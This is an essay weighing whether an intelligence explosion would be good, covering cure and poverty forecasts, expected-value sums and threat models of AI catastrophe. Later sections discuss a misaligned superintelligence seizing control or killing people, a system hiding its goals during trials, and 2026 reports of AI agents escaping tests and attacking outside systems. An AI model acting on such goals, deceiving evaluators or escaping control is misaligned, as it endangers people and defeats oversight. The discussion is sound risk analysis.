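# Would an intelligence explosion be good or bad? How to weigh the end of disease and poverty against subjugation and the destruction of sentient life

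## What an intelligence explosion is and what calling it good would mean

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. It happens when AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same. Many writers call the event "the singularity" and the process "recursive self-improvement". People who take the idea seriously disagree about whether to welcome it. A superintelligence might cure every disease and end poverty. It might also leave humans under the control of machines, or kill all sentient life on Earth. Nobody has observed any of these outcomes, and they are so different in kind that it is not immediately clear how to compare them.

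### Good's argument and Chalmers's three levels

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

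The philosopher David Chalmers brought the argument to academic philosophy. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) quotes Good's passage but stops just before the condition that people keep control of the machine. The omission matters a good deal for the question of value, because without the condition, the great benefit Good promises seems to follow from intelligence alone.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person alive. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds that person by about as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argues that AI will arrive within centuries and that each later level will follow within decades, unless a "defeater" intervenes. Defeaters include disasters and resource shortages, but he thinks the most likely one is unwillingness, where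 people or the machines themselves decide not to build the next generation. Judging whether an explosion would be good therefore has some practical use, since a society that thought it would be bad might try to prevent it.

The argument depends most on the step from AI+ to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which says that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a matching gain in the ability to build intelligent machines. He also describes how the thesis could fail. A 10% gain in one generation could lead to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, until progress nearly stops.

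Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn that worry into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They follow an improvement round a loop: better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models find better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input changes by one per cent. Write A for the efficiency of the algorithms, Ȧ for the rate at which they improve, and C for the capabilities of the models. Progress then accelerates without any extra staff or chips if

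ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) > 1.

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. It is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, because ideas get harder to find. The second term adds the contribution made through AI. Growth is exponential if the two terms sum to exactly one, and slows if they sum to less. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. On this model he was too confident, because even machines that do all the research may not raise the sum above one, or may do so only until some other input runs short.

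Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of improvement takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. He also points to a neglected intermediate class of growth, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Whether growth becomes infinite matters little for judging whether an explosion would be good, since growth that is merely very fast could also cure diseases or kill people. Chalmers's core definition requires only the recursive mechanism and superintelligence as the result.

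### How things stand in late 2026

AI systems already do a substantial part of the work of building AI. Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026), in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite Anthropic's own report that its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Because software can be copied, full automation could add the equivalent of millions more and compress years of progress into months or less. Dong (2026), in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news account of the paper, gives the figures behind this. Historically,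 the return to research effort in three areas of AI research has been between about 1.2 and 1.9, and a return above one means that each round of progress can make the next one faster. If AI research became fully automated and returns stayed that high, both of which are far from certain, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks.

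AI is already speeding up AI research, and the effect is growing, but it is still unclear whether the loop can sustain itself. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's loop, while others see something as mundane as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI ability, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents at about 9%. On those figures, a 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of roughly 6%, and then one of 3 or 4%, which looks much like Chalmers's failing series. But they add that the return has been increasing, and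 the news since then points the same way. *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, by Woodhouse, reports that in November Anthropic acknowledged that its pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes forecasters shortening their timelines after a report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. He sees a substantial chance of superintelligence in 2027 but warns against treating it as the default. A doubled pace would not show that the loop sustains itself, because more chips and more money also speed up progress, and the test for a self-sustaining loop holds both fixed.

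### Good for whom, and good from where

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of value. The agent-relative, or "subjective", value of an outcome is how good it is for a particular person and those that person cares about. Its agent-neutral, or "objective", value is how good it is from no one's standpoint in particular. He takes for granted that ending disease and poverty would be good and that destroying all sentient life would be bad. He says that machines subjugating people would be "at least subjectively bad", which leaves open whether it would also be objectively bad.

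He finds other outcomes harder to classify as good or bad. Many people, though not all, would think immortality good for them. Some would mourn the rapid loss of existing traditions. Great progress in science may be objectively good and still have bad consequences. Living through the explosion might itself be bad for people if it meant constant competition and instability or made some intellectual work seem pointless.

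One outcome on Chalmers's list, the complete replacement of humans by nonhuman systems, scores very differently on agent-relative and objective value. For a forty-year-old woman with two children, its agent-relative value is about as low as it can be, because the resulting world has no place for her, her children, or anyone she hoped would carry on what she cares about. Yet Chalmers sees a case that the same outcome would be objectively good, at least for someone who holds that the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. On that view, a planet of highly intelligent machines contains more value than a planet of people.

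The conclusion in that case depends almost entirely on the "at least" clause. Someone who thinks that lives matter because of how they feel to those living them will first want to know whether the machines feel anything. If they do not, the replacement is a disaster on both measures. So stepping back from one's own interests gives an answer only when combined with a theory of what makes a life valuable. The difficulty with agent-relative value is different, because the answer can differ from person to person. A patient whose disease ordinary research will not cure in time and a healthy parent of small children can agree on every probability and still rank the gamble differently.

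Chalmers does not weigh his lists against each other. He says people are uncertain about both facts and values. They do not know what the world after an explosion would be like, and even with a full description of it, they would find its value hard to assess. More evidence could reduce the uncertainty about facts, but it is much less clear what would reduce the uncertainty about values.

Some of the factual uncertainty concerns intelligence itself. People care about an explosion because it might increase particular abilities, such as the ability to do science, make weapons, keep the peace or be happy. Those abilities will grow only to the extent that they are correlated with the capacity that is amplifying itself. Chalmers finds that link more plausible for science than for happiness, although he allows that better designers might at least be able to build happier systems. An explosion could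 therefore transform medicine and do little for contentment. He also expects that what happens in a world with superintelligence may depend largely on what the superintelligence values, so systems with human values could presumably bring about a world that reflects those values. This is close to Good's condition, but with shared values instead of docility.

Chalmers reasonably withholds a verdict, though he thinks tentative comparisons are possible. But governments and companies cannot put off a verdict for long. A government that permits or forbids automated AI research is acting on some view, even if unwritten, of whether the result is worth the risk.

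### The baseline

An intelligence explosion can be good or bad only in comparison with something, and the natural baseline is what would happen without it. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion could "dramatically bring forward" the benefits of AI, which implies that those benefits would have come later anyway. Suppose that ordinary research would end some disease in 2100 and an explosion would end it in 2035. The explosion would spare sixty-five years' worth of patients, which is a great deal, but the absence of the disease after 2100 would not count as one of its benefits.

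The baseline is not safe either. Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." If this extreme claim were true, almost any gamble on building the machine would look attractive. The philosopher Jesse Prinz made a milder point in a commentary on Chalmers, that people may destroy themselves through disease, environmental damage or weapons before any explosion takes place. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answers "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and moves on, since for his purposes such a disaster is one more defeater. But when judging whether an explosion would be good, a danger in the baseline counts in its favour only if superintelligence would reduce that danger. The danger of nuclear weapons, for example, would not count in favour of an explosion that left the world's arsenals as they were.

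Whether an intelligence explosion would be good also depends on the alternative it is compared with. If the alternative is never building superintelligence, the explosion's benefits include everything good that superintelligence could do. But if superintelligence would otherwise be built slowly, over several decades, the only benefit is the time saved, which must be weighed against any extra danger from hurrying. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore reach opposite verdicts if they use different baselines.

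### Expected value, and the order of the work

Since nobody knows which outcome an explosion would bring, the usual tool is expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The numbers below are invented, and the scale sets the end of all sentient life at zero.

| Outcome of an explosion | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease and poverty end, and people keep control | 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 |
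| Machines subjugate people | 0.20 | 200 | 40 |
| All sentient life ends | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | | 740 |

Whether 740 is good depends on the baseline. Suppose slow progress without an explosion is worth 800, with a 10% chance that some other catastrophe reduces that to zero. The baseline then has an expected value of 0.9 × 800 = 720, which is 20 less than the explosion's. If the chance of catastrophe is only 5%, the baseline's expected value rises to 760, and the explosion is worse by 20.

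Small changes elsewhere in the sum have the same effect. Moving three percentage points of probability from the best outcome to the worst lowers the explosion's expected value from the baseline of 720 to 710, which makes it worse than the alternative. If the probabilities stay at the baseline, but someone thinks subjugation is worse than the end of all life and values it at −200, the expected value drops to 660. Nobody knows the chance of extinction to within three percentage points, so the sum can't settle the question by itself. It is more useful for finding out which disagreements matter, and whether they are about facts or values.

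An assessment therefore has a natural order. The first step is to list the possible outcomes, because leaving one out treats its probability as zero without any argument. The second is to estimate how likely each outcome is and how much it would change, and to do the same for the baseline. The third is to decide who and what counts, whether only people now alive or also future people, animals and perhaps machines, because the outcomes can't be given values until that is settled. Only then can the totals be calculated. The last step is to choose, which takes further judgement because a lead of 20 points based on guesses might justify going ahead, waiting for better guesses, or refusing to gamble at all.

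## Estimating the benefits: disease, ageing and poverty

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that about 61 million people died in 2023, or 167,000 a day, in an announcement reprinted by the magazine POZ. Ending disease would not have saved all of them, because some died in accidents, wars and murders. The number of deaths a particular cure would prevent is also hard to estimate, because countries reported a cause for only about a third of that year's deaths.

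The biggest targets are noncommunicable diseases, such as cancer and diabetes, which people do not catch from one another. UN News (2025), drawing on WHO figures, reported that these diseases are the leading causes of death before age seventy. They are also killing more people early as populations grow and age.

Death counts leave out much of the harm from illness, so WHO also estimates healthy life expectancy, the number of years a newborn can expect to live in good health. A woman who dies at eighty after eight years of severe dementia has lost most of those years too. Depression can take decades of good health from someone who lives to old age, so curing it might be one of the greatest benefits even if it barely changed the number of deaths.

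Ordinary progress against disease has been real but uneven. According to WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026), life expectancy and healthy life expectancy are still slightly below their 2019 levels. Alain Labrique, a WHO director quoted in Scientific American, says the Covid pandemic erased nearly a decade of gains. A baseline that extends the pre-2019 trend would therefore overstate ordinary progress.

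Ordinary progress against poverty has stopped. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. Its *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) puts their number at 811 million, or one person in ten, and the rate has not changed since 2019. If growth continues at the rates of the past decade, the number will be higher in 2030 than it is today. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty* gives 826 million for the same year as the World Bank's figure, a difference too small to matter here. Older reports give much lower numbers because they use a line of $2.15. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains that raising the line added 125 million people to the count, although the world had not become poorer.

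### Amodei's compressed century

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, is the fullest statement of the hopeful case. It describes the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI". By this Amodei means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which builds AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in people believing him. But he also warns that everything he predicts "could very easily be wrong".

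His central claim is that powerful AI would give us "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". He imagines the AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would choose the experiments, direct robots or human assistants to run them, and invent new methods.

Amodei thinks that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique. Examples are genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a method for editing genes. The same researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or waiting. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend on one another, millions of AI scientists could pursue many at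 once. He concludes that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold. He doubts that it could rise a hundredfold, because some experiments have to follow others and cells take time to grow.

| Target | Amodei's forecast | What he expects to be hardest |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains in hospitals |
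| Cancer | Deaths and new cases fall by 95% or more | Rare, difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Screening embryos prevents most of it, and gene editing cures most existing cases | Conditions that affect a large share of the body's cells |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Reversing existing damage |
| Mental illness | Cures for most conditions | Conditions that stem from the brain's structure |
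| Ageing | Human lifespan doubles to about 150 | Knowing within the decade that it has doubled |

Amodei's forecast of a 95% cut in cancer deaths is more ambitious than his own premises allow. He points out that the death rate from cancer has fallen by about 2% a year for decades. If AI delivers fifty to a hundred years of progress at that pace, it should cut the rate by between 64% and 87%. That would be an extraordinary achievement, but a 95% cut would take almost 150 years of progress at the same pace, so it needs a further breakthrough beyond that trend.

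The forecast for ageing has weaker support. Amodei observes that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, and says that another doubling would be "on trend". But he acknowledges that the first doubling came mostly from preventing early deaths, many of them in childhood. The next would require slowing ageing itself, and success at preventing early deaths is not much evidence that this can be done. His better evidence is that some drugs already lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%.

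The powerful AI that Amodei describes also falls short of superintelligence. He expects AI to build better AI, but thinks this will change the world less than people imagine, because intelligence will no longer be what limits progress. If he is right, his essay supports using AI in medicine more clearly than it supports an intelligence explosion, because a society that could stop at millions of genius-level machines would still get most of the cures.

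### What AI has done for medicine so far

AI's best-known success in biology is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who uses computers to design proteins that do not exist in nature, including some that bind to viruses or cancer cells. Amodei calls AlphaFold a "proof of principle" because it outperformed decades of careful physics modelling, although he admits that it is a narrow tool in a narrow domain.

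How much it proves is open to dispute. Knowing a protein's shape helps a chemist find a molecule that sticks to it, but doesn't show whether blocking that protein will help a patient. Finding that out takes a clinical trial, which comes after all of this work. Better evidence for the compressed century than prizes for predicting structures would be AI-designed drugs that pass large trials more often than other drugs, or that get from first idea to approval much faster.

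### What intelligence cannot hurry

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei, McCarty doubts that biologists could yet make full use of a superintelligence, because they lack the data to train it. Biologists cannot reliably predict whether a gene from a common plant will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to test it. Hundreds of genes in *E. coli*, the most studied microbe, still have no known function. When researchers deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed normal.

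McCarty points out that building a virtual cell accurate enough to experiment on would first require measuring a great many real ones, which is slow. Inserting DNA into a cell takes up to a week of work, and human cells divide about once a day. The price of making DNA fell from about $20 to $0.10 per letter over 25 years, but has not fallen since 2020. Robots would help less than one might expect. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months on a failing experiment before discovering that a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket.

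These limits are reasons to expect a slow start, but they may not be permanent. McCarty himself proposes ways around several of them, such as bacteria that divide twice as fast, and a superintelligence would presumably think of more.

Clinical trials limit how much faster laboratory work can speed up drug development. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four in the laboratory and six in trials and approval. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years, and even instant laboratory work would leave six. To make the whole process ten times faster, AI would have to shorten the trials as well.

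Amodei thinks clinical trials could be much faster. He argues that they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and detecting such a small effect takes a huge study. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against Covid in nine months because they worked so well, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If better science produced drugs with large, obvious effects, trials might take about a year in total.

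This is plausible for an infection that kills within weeks, less plausible for slow diseases, and least plausible for ageing. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* claims that even if a treatment that lengthened life by half existed today, proving it worked would take at least fifty years. That sets the standard of proof too high. A drug that halved the death rate among eighty-year-olds would show its effect within a few years, because many people in the trial would otherwise have died by then. But such a trial would not show whether the drug is safe to take from the age of thirty, or whether anyone will reach 150. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of ageing, so that researchers can see early on whether a treatment is working.

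The time it takes to develop one drug also doesn't determine how many drugs arrive each year. If trials always took six years but companies ran ten times as many at once, cures would arrive at ten times the old rate after six years. Amodei has this in mind when he combines an unavoidable delay with "massive parallelism". Cures would arrive that fast only if there were enough patients, doctors and hospitals for ten times as many trials, and AI does not multiply those as it multiplies software.

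Some treatments are also hard to manufacture. In CAR-T therapy, doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack the cancer and put them back, so each patient needs a separate batch. Medicines also have to reach people, and UN News reports that underinvestment in basic health care and a shortage of skilled staff are already holding countries back. Amodei guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He expects more from treatments that need little organisation, such as a single-dose malaria vaccine.

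### When one slow task holds back the rest

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025) gives a general economic model of this problem. It treats the economy as a long list of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. The tasks are complements, so extra output from one does little to make up for a shortage of another. For example, a hospital with a thousand scanners and one nurse is not a thousand times better than a hospital with one of each.

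Write K for the quantity of machines, L for the number of workers and β for the share of tasks that machines can do. When the tasks are fairly strong complements (an elasticity of substitution of one half), Jones's formula for output becomes

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L).

Output cannot exceed L/(1−β)², however large K becomes. The table illustrates this limit for 100 workers, using invented numbers. The last row uses Jones's assumption that a machine and a worker are interchangeable within any one task that machines can do.

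| Machines | Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 200 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 400 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 90% | 9,250 | 86 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100,100 | 1 |

If people still do half the tasks, having a thousand times as many machines only doubles output. Raising the automated share to 90% then increases output more than twentyfold, and automating the last tenth of the tasks increases it another elevenfold.

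The historical record fits the cautious reading. Jones notes that people have been automating work for 150 years, with engines, electricity, semiconductors and the internet, yet income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year throughout. He suggests that AI may be the latest great idea that stops growth from slowing down. But he also thinks growth could explode if machines did every research task, because that would remove the bottleneck in research. He expects AI to change the world much more than the internet did, over roughly thirty years instead of five.

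I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine belongs in the last row of the table because it surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but nursing, building and running a trial also involve physical work. The bottleneck argument is therefore a strong reason to expect delay while capable robots lag behind capable software, though it gives little reason to expect a permanent limit.

### How many deaths would earlier cures avert?

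Suppose that a group of diseases kills 40 million people a year, an invented figure equal to about two-thirds of all deaths. Ordinary research would cure them in ten years, and an intelligence explosion produces the cures now. For each year, the number of deaths averted is

D × (c₁ − c₀),

where D is the number of people the diseases would kill that year if nobody had the cures, c₁ is the share of patients whom the cures reach with the explosion, and c₀ is the share they would have reached without it. Adding up the years gives the total. The second term does the subtracting. Once ordinary research would have reached everyone, c₀ equals one and the explosion gets no further credit.

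If the cures reached everyone immediately, the explosion would avert 40 million deaths a year for ten years, or 400 million in total. If nobody received them for five years, and only half of patients received them for the next five, after which ordinary research would have reached everyone anyway, it would avert 5 × 40 million × ½, or 100 million.

That comparison understates the benefit of an explosion, because it assumes obstacles for the AI's cures but perfect delivery for ordinary ones. Suppose ordinary cures also took five years to reach anyone and then reached only half of patients. The explosion would still put treatment ten years ahead, since the equal delays cancel out, but it would avert 200 million deaths because only half of patients would benefit from the earlier treatment.

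Ordinary medicine would also improve in the years before the cures arrived. If it reduced deaths from these diseases by 2% a year, as it has for cancer, D would shrink and so would every total.

| Delivery of the cures | Deaths averted if D stays at 40 million | Deaths averted if D falls by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate and worldwide, with or without the explosion | 400 million | 366 million |
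| Five-year delay and half coverage for the explosion's cures only | 100 million | 87 million |
| Five-year delay and half coverage in both cases | 200 million | 165 million |

The cures and the date of their discovery are the same in every row. So people who quote 400 million may agree completely with people who quote 87 million about what AI can do, and disagree only about clinics, budgets and what would have happened otherwise. Even the lowest figure is higher than the number of people who die from all causes in a year.

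The ten-year head start is an assumption. If AI makes research ten times faster, a cure that was eleven years away arrives about ten years early, and one that was fifty years away arrives forty-five years early. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the diseases that researchers are furthest from curing, and forecasts of cures are least reliable for those diseases.

Years of life gained are a better measure of benefit than deaths averted, because averting a death only postpones it. A man cured of cancer at eighty may die of a stroke at eighty-three. Curing one disease of old age therefore does less than its share of deaths suggests, since the people it would have killed remain at risk from others. Slowing ageing would reduce many of these diseases at once, and the gains could be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years for people who do not age, though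 whether such a long life would be good is a separate question.

### Why greater output might not end poverty

Most people who have escaped extreme poverty did so through economic growth. The World Bank's *Poverty* page credits growth in East and South Asia for most of the fall in the number of poor people since 1990, when there were 2.3 billion. An income of $2 a day takes about twenty years to reach $3 if it grows by 2% a year, and just over four years if it grows by 10%.

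Amodei describes annual growth of 20% in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's present level in five to ten years. He calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". Only the later date fits that growth rate, since $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. If the 20% refers to the whole economy rather than income per person, population growth would make it take longer still.

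The World Bank has also become surprisingly hopeful about AI. *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), Premier Media's reprint of a Bank press release, claims that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. This depends on governments closing gaps in electricity, internet access, skills and institutions, which are much the same gaps that keep countries poor today. The Bank expects that by 2030, 87% of extremely poor people will live in sub-Saharan Africa, in places affected by conflict and fragile government, or in both. Better planning will do little for a village in a war zone, and Amodei himself sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace.

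Even if growth does come, it helps poor people only if some of the income reaches them, which at present happens mainly through work. The World Bank finds that nearly all poor households own a single productive asset, their own capacity to work. Paying poor workers what comparable non-poor workers earn could cut poverty by nearly half. AI would therefore do a great deal of good if it made farmers and seamstresses more productive, but replacing them would destroy the value of their only asset.

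The hopeful argument about wages is that people will keep doing the work that machines do badly, and that this work will become very valuable. Amodei points out that if AI does 90% of a job, the worker who does the other 10% becomes far more productive. Jones gives the example of radiologists, whose pay can stay high because software does only some of their tasks. In the table of machines and workers, the wage likewise rises from 1 to 86 as machines take over 90% of the tasks.

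In the last row, machines can do everything. Output is 500 times its starting level, but the wage has fallen back to 1 because a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. Almost all the income goes to the machines' owners. The model is crude, and customers may keep paying for human musicians, athletes and nurses because they are human. Still, the model shows that rising wages early in automation are no evidence that wages will stay high. Amodei agrees that comparative advantage will eventually stop protecting workers, and he finds this economic problem harder than the question of how people will find meaning in life.

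Poor countries could lose out well before that. The Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk in low- and middle-income countries, less than a third of the share in rich ones. But this estimate covers only present systems and existing jobs. East Asia grew rich by exporting goods manufactured with cheap labour. If robots in rich countries can make the same goods for less, countries that have not yet industrialised may never get those factory jobs.

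When work no longer pays, people's income has to come from what they own or from what others are willing to share. Jones stresses that a world in which AI changes everything would have an enormous amount to share, and cost would not be the obstacle. Giving every extremely poor person the full $3 a day would cost at most about $890 billion a year, roughly 3% of current US output. In an economy ten times as large, the same sum would be 0.3%.

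But rich countries could already afford most or all of this sum and have not paid it, so greater wealth alone may not persuade them to. A universal basic income, which Amodei mentions as a small part of a solution, would normally go to a country's own residents, and most extremely poor people live in countries that own few of the machines. Shares in AI companies would give them a firmer claim than yearly aid, which a new government can cancel in a single budget. But someone would have to give them the shares, either while poor workers still had some bargaining power or out of generosity afterwards.

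The assessment's opening table of outcomes gave a probability of 0.70 to a single good result, in which disease and poverty end and people keep control. But disease could end while poverty continues. If there is a 60% chance that the income reaches the poorest when people keep control, the probability of ending both is 0.42. The remaining 0.28 is the probability that diseases are cured but hundreds of millions of people still live on less than $3 a day.

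## Estimating the catastrophes: extinction, subjugation and the loss of all sentient life

People who work on AI often sum up the bad outcomes in one number, the "probability of doom", but they use it for different events. According to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI drives humans extinct within a decade above 10%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two other well-known figures. Yoshua Bengio's 20%, from 2023, was the chance that things turn out "catastrophic", and Dario Amodei's 10–25% was the chance that something goes badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul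 Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, which people could survive.

Some definitions of catastrophe include much less severe events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An event can meet that standard without killing anyone, so these percentages are almost no help in estimating the chance of extinction.

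### Six outcomes behind one number

| Outcome | Do people survive? | Who decides how they live? | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of all sentient life | No, and animals die too | Nobody is left | Machine industry makes the Earth uninhabitable |
| Human extinction | No | Nobody is left | An AI releases engineered viruses |
| Subjugation by machines | Yes | Machines | A misaligned AI seizes control but leaves people alive |
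| Subjugation by a few people | Yes | Whoever commands the machines | A small group uses AI to stage a coup |
| Gradual loss of influence | At first | Companies and governments that no longer need them | AI replaces people in one role after another |
| Lasting mass suffering | Perhaps | Whoever holds power | Cruelty, carried-out threats, or neglect of minds that can feel |

A virus that killed every human would leave most other animals alive. To end all sentient life, an AI would have to change the planet, for example by building factories and power plants until their waste heat made the Earth too hot for animals. The end of all sentient life therefore can't be more likely than human extinction, and it is probably much less likely. Even if every animal died, sentient life might continue if the remaining machines could feel.

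Lasting mass suffering could come about in several ways. A ruler whom nobody can overthrow might torture opponents indefinitely. Rival AI systems might threaten beings that the other side cares about and then carry out the threats. An economy might also run on huge numbers of sentient digital minds whose welfare nobody checks. Those minds could suffer without anyone wishing them harm, as chickens do on factory farms.

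### The argument that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the most extreme forecast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares means the title literally. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he describes "the last human drawing the last breath" and calls this the most likely outcome. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the book's claims about intelligence, training and inspection, which are the first three of the six premises below.

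1. Human intelligence is not a ceiling, so AI can go far beyond it.
2. Engineers grow neural networks instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and they can't read its goals from those numbers.
3. Training a system to behave well does not give it the goals its trainers intended. Evolution selected humans for having children, and humans invented contraception.
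4. A superintelligence with other goals would do better without people, who use resources it could use and might build a rival.
5. In a conflict with humanity, it would win.
6. Engineers get no second attempt, because the first serious failure kills the people who would have learned from it.

The second premise is the least controversial. The third is plausible in some form, since a system's behaviour in training is compatible with many different goals. The step from the third to the fourth is much harder to justify, because a system whose goals differ slightly from the intended ones might still want people to live well, or might have no strong preferences about the world.

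The philosopher David Thorstad's *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) raises a related objection to mathematical results that aim to show that power helps an agent achieve most goals. It argues that the leading results fall well short of showing that artificial agents are likely to disempower humanity. An agent may benefit from power without trying to seize it, just as most companies would do better with more money but few rob banks. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that companies hold back because the police would catch them, whereas nobody could catch a superintelligence. That reply works only if a superintelligence would have no other reason to hold back, which depends on what training has made it want.

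The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the fifth premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An AI gets power largely when people connect it to factories, bank accounts and weapons, and organisations usually do that slowly, after trying the system where mistakes do little harm. An AI that pursued its instructions in absurd or dangerous ways would fail those trials. One reply is that a clever enough system would behave well in the trials and wait. The disagreement is therefore about whether such a system could hide its goals from investigators who can copy it, test it thousands of times and use other AI systems to watch it.

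Researchers also disagree about whether an AI could physically kill everyone. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, tells Scripps News that a much smarter AI could trick a laboratory worker into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, answers that each step must happen in the right order and at the right temperature, and that one misplaced piece ruins the whole. His objection is stronger against an AI with one attempt and one laboratory than against one with years and many laboratories. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that nobody can prove or disprove such a forecast. That is fair for the forecast as a whole, but researchers can test several of its premises, including whether training produces the intended goals.

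In 2026, AI agents broke out of tests and attacked outside systems without permission. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, credits these incidents with bringing the risk into public debate. They show that developers can already lose control of their systems for a time, but not that any system wants lasting power or could hold it.

Accepting the conclusion requires high confidence in each premise. If a reader gives each of the six premises an 80% chance of being true, assuming that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has a 26% chance of being sound. At 95% each, the chance is 74%, and at 99% each, it is about 94%. Assuming the earlier premises are true is essential because, as Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, multiplying guessed probabilities can mislead when the uncertainties are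 linked. If AI acquires strange goals and hides them, it is also more likely to win, so someone who estimates each premise separately will probably get too low a figure.

So the argument doesn't justify near-certainty, but it doesn't need exotic assumptions either. A reader who thinks each step is more likely than not, but not certain, should still estimate a risk that would be intolerable in any other technology.

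### Coups by people who command AI

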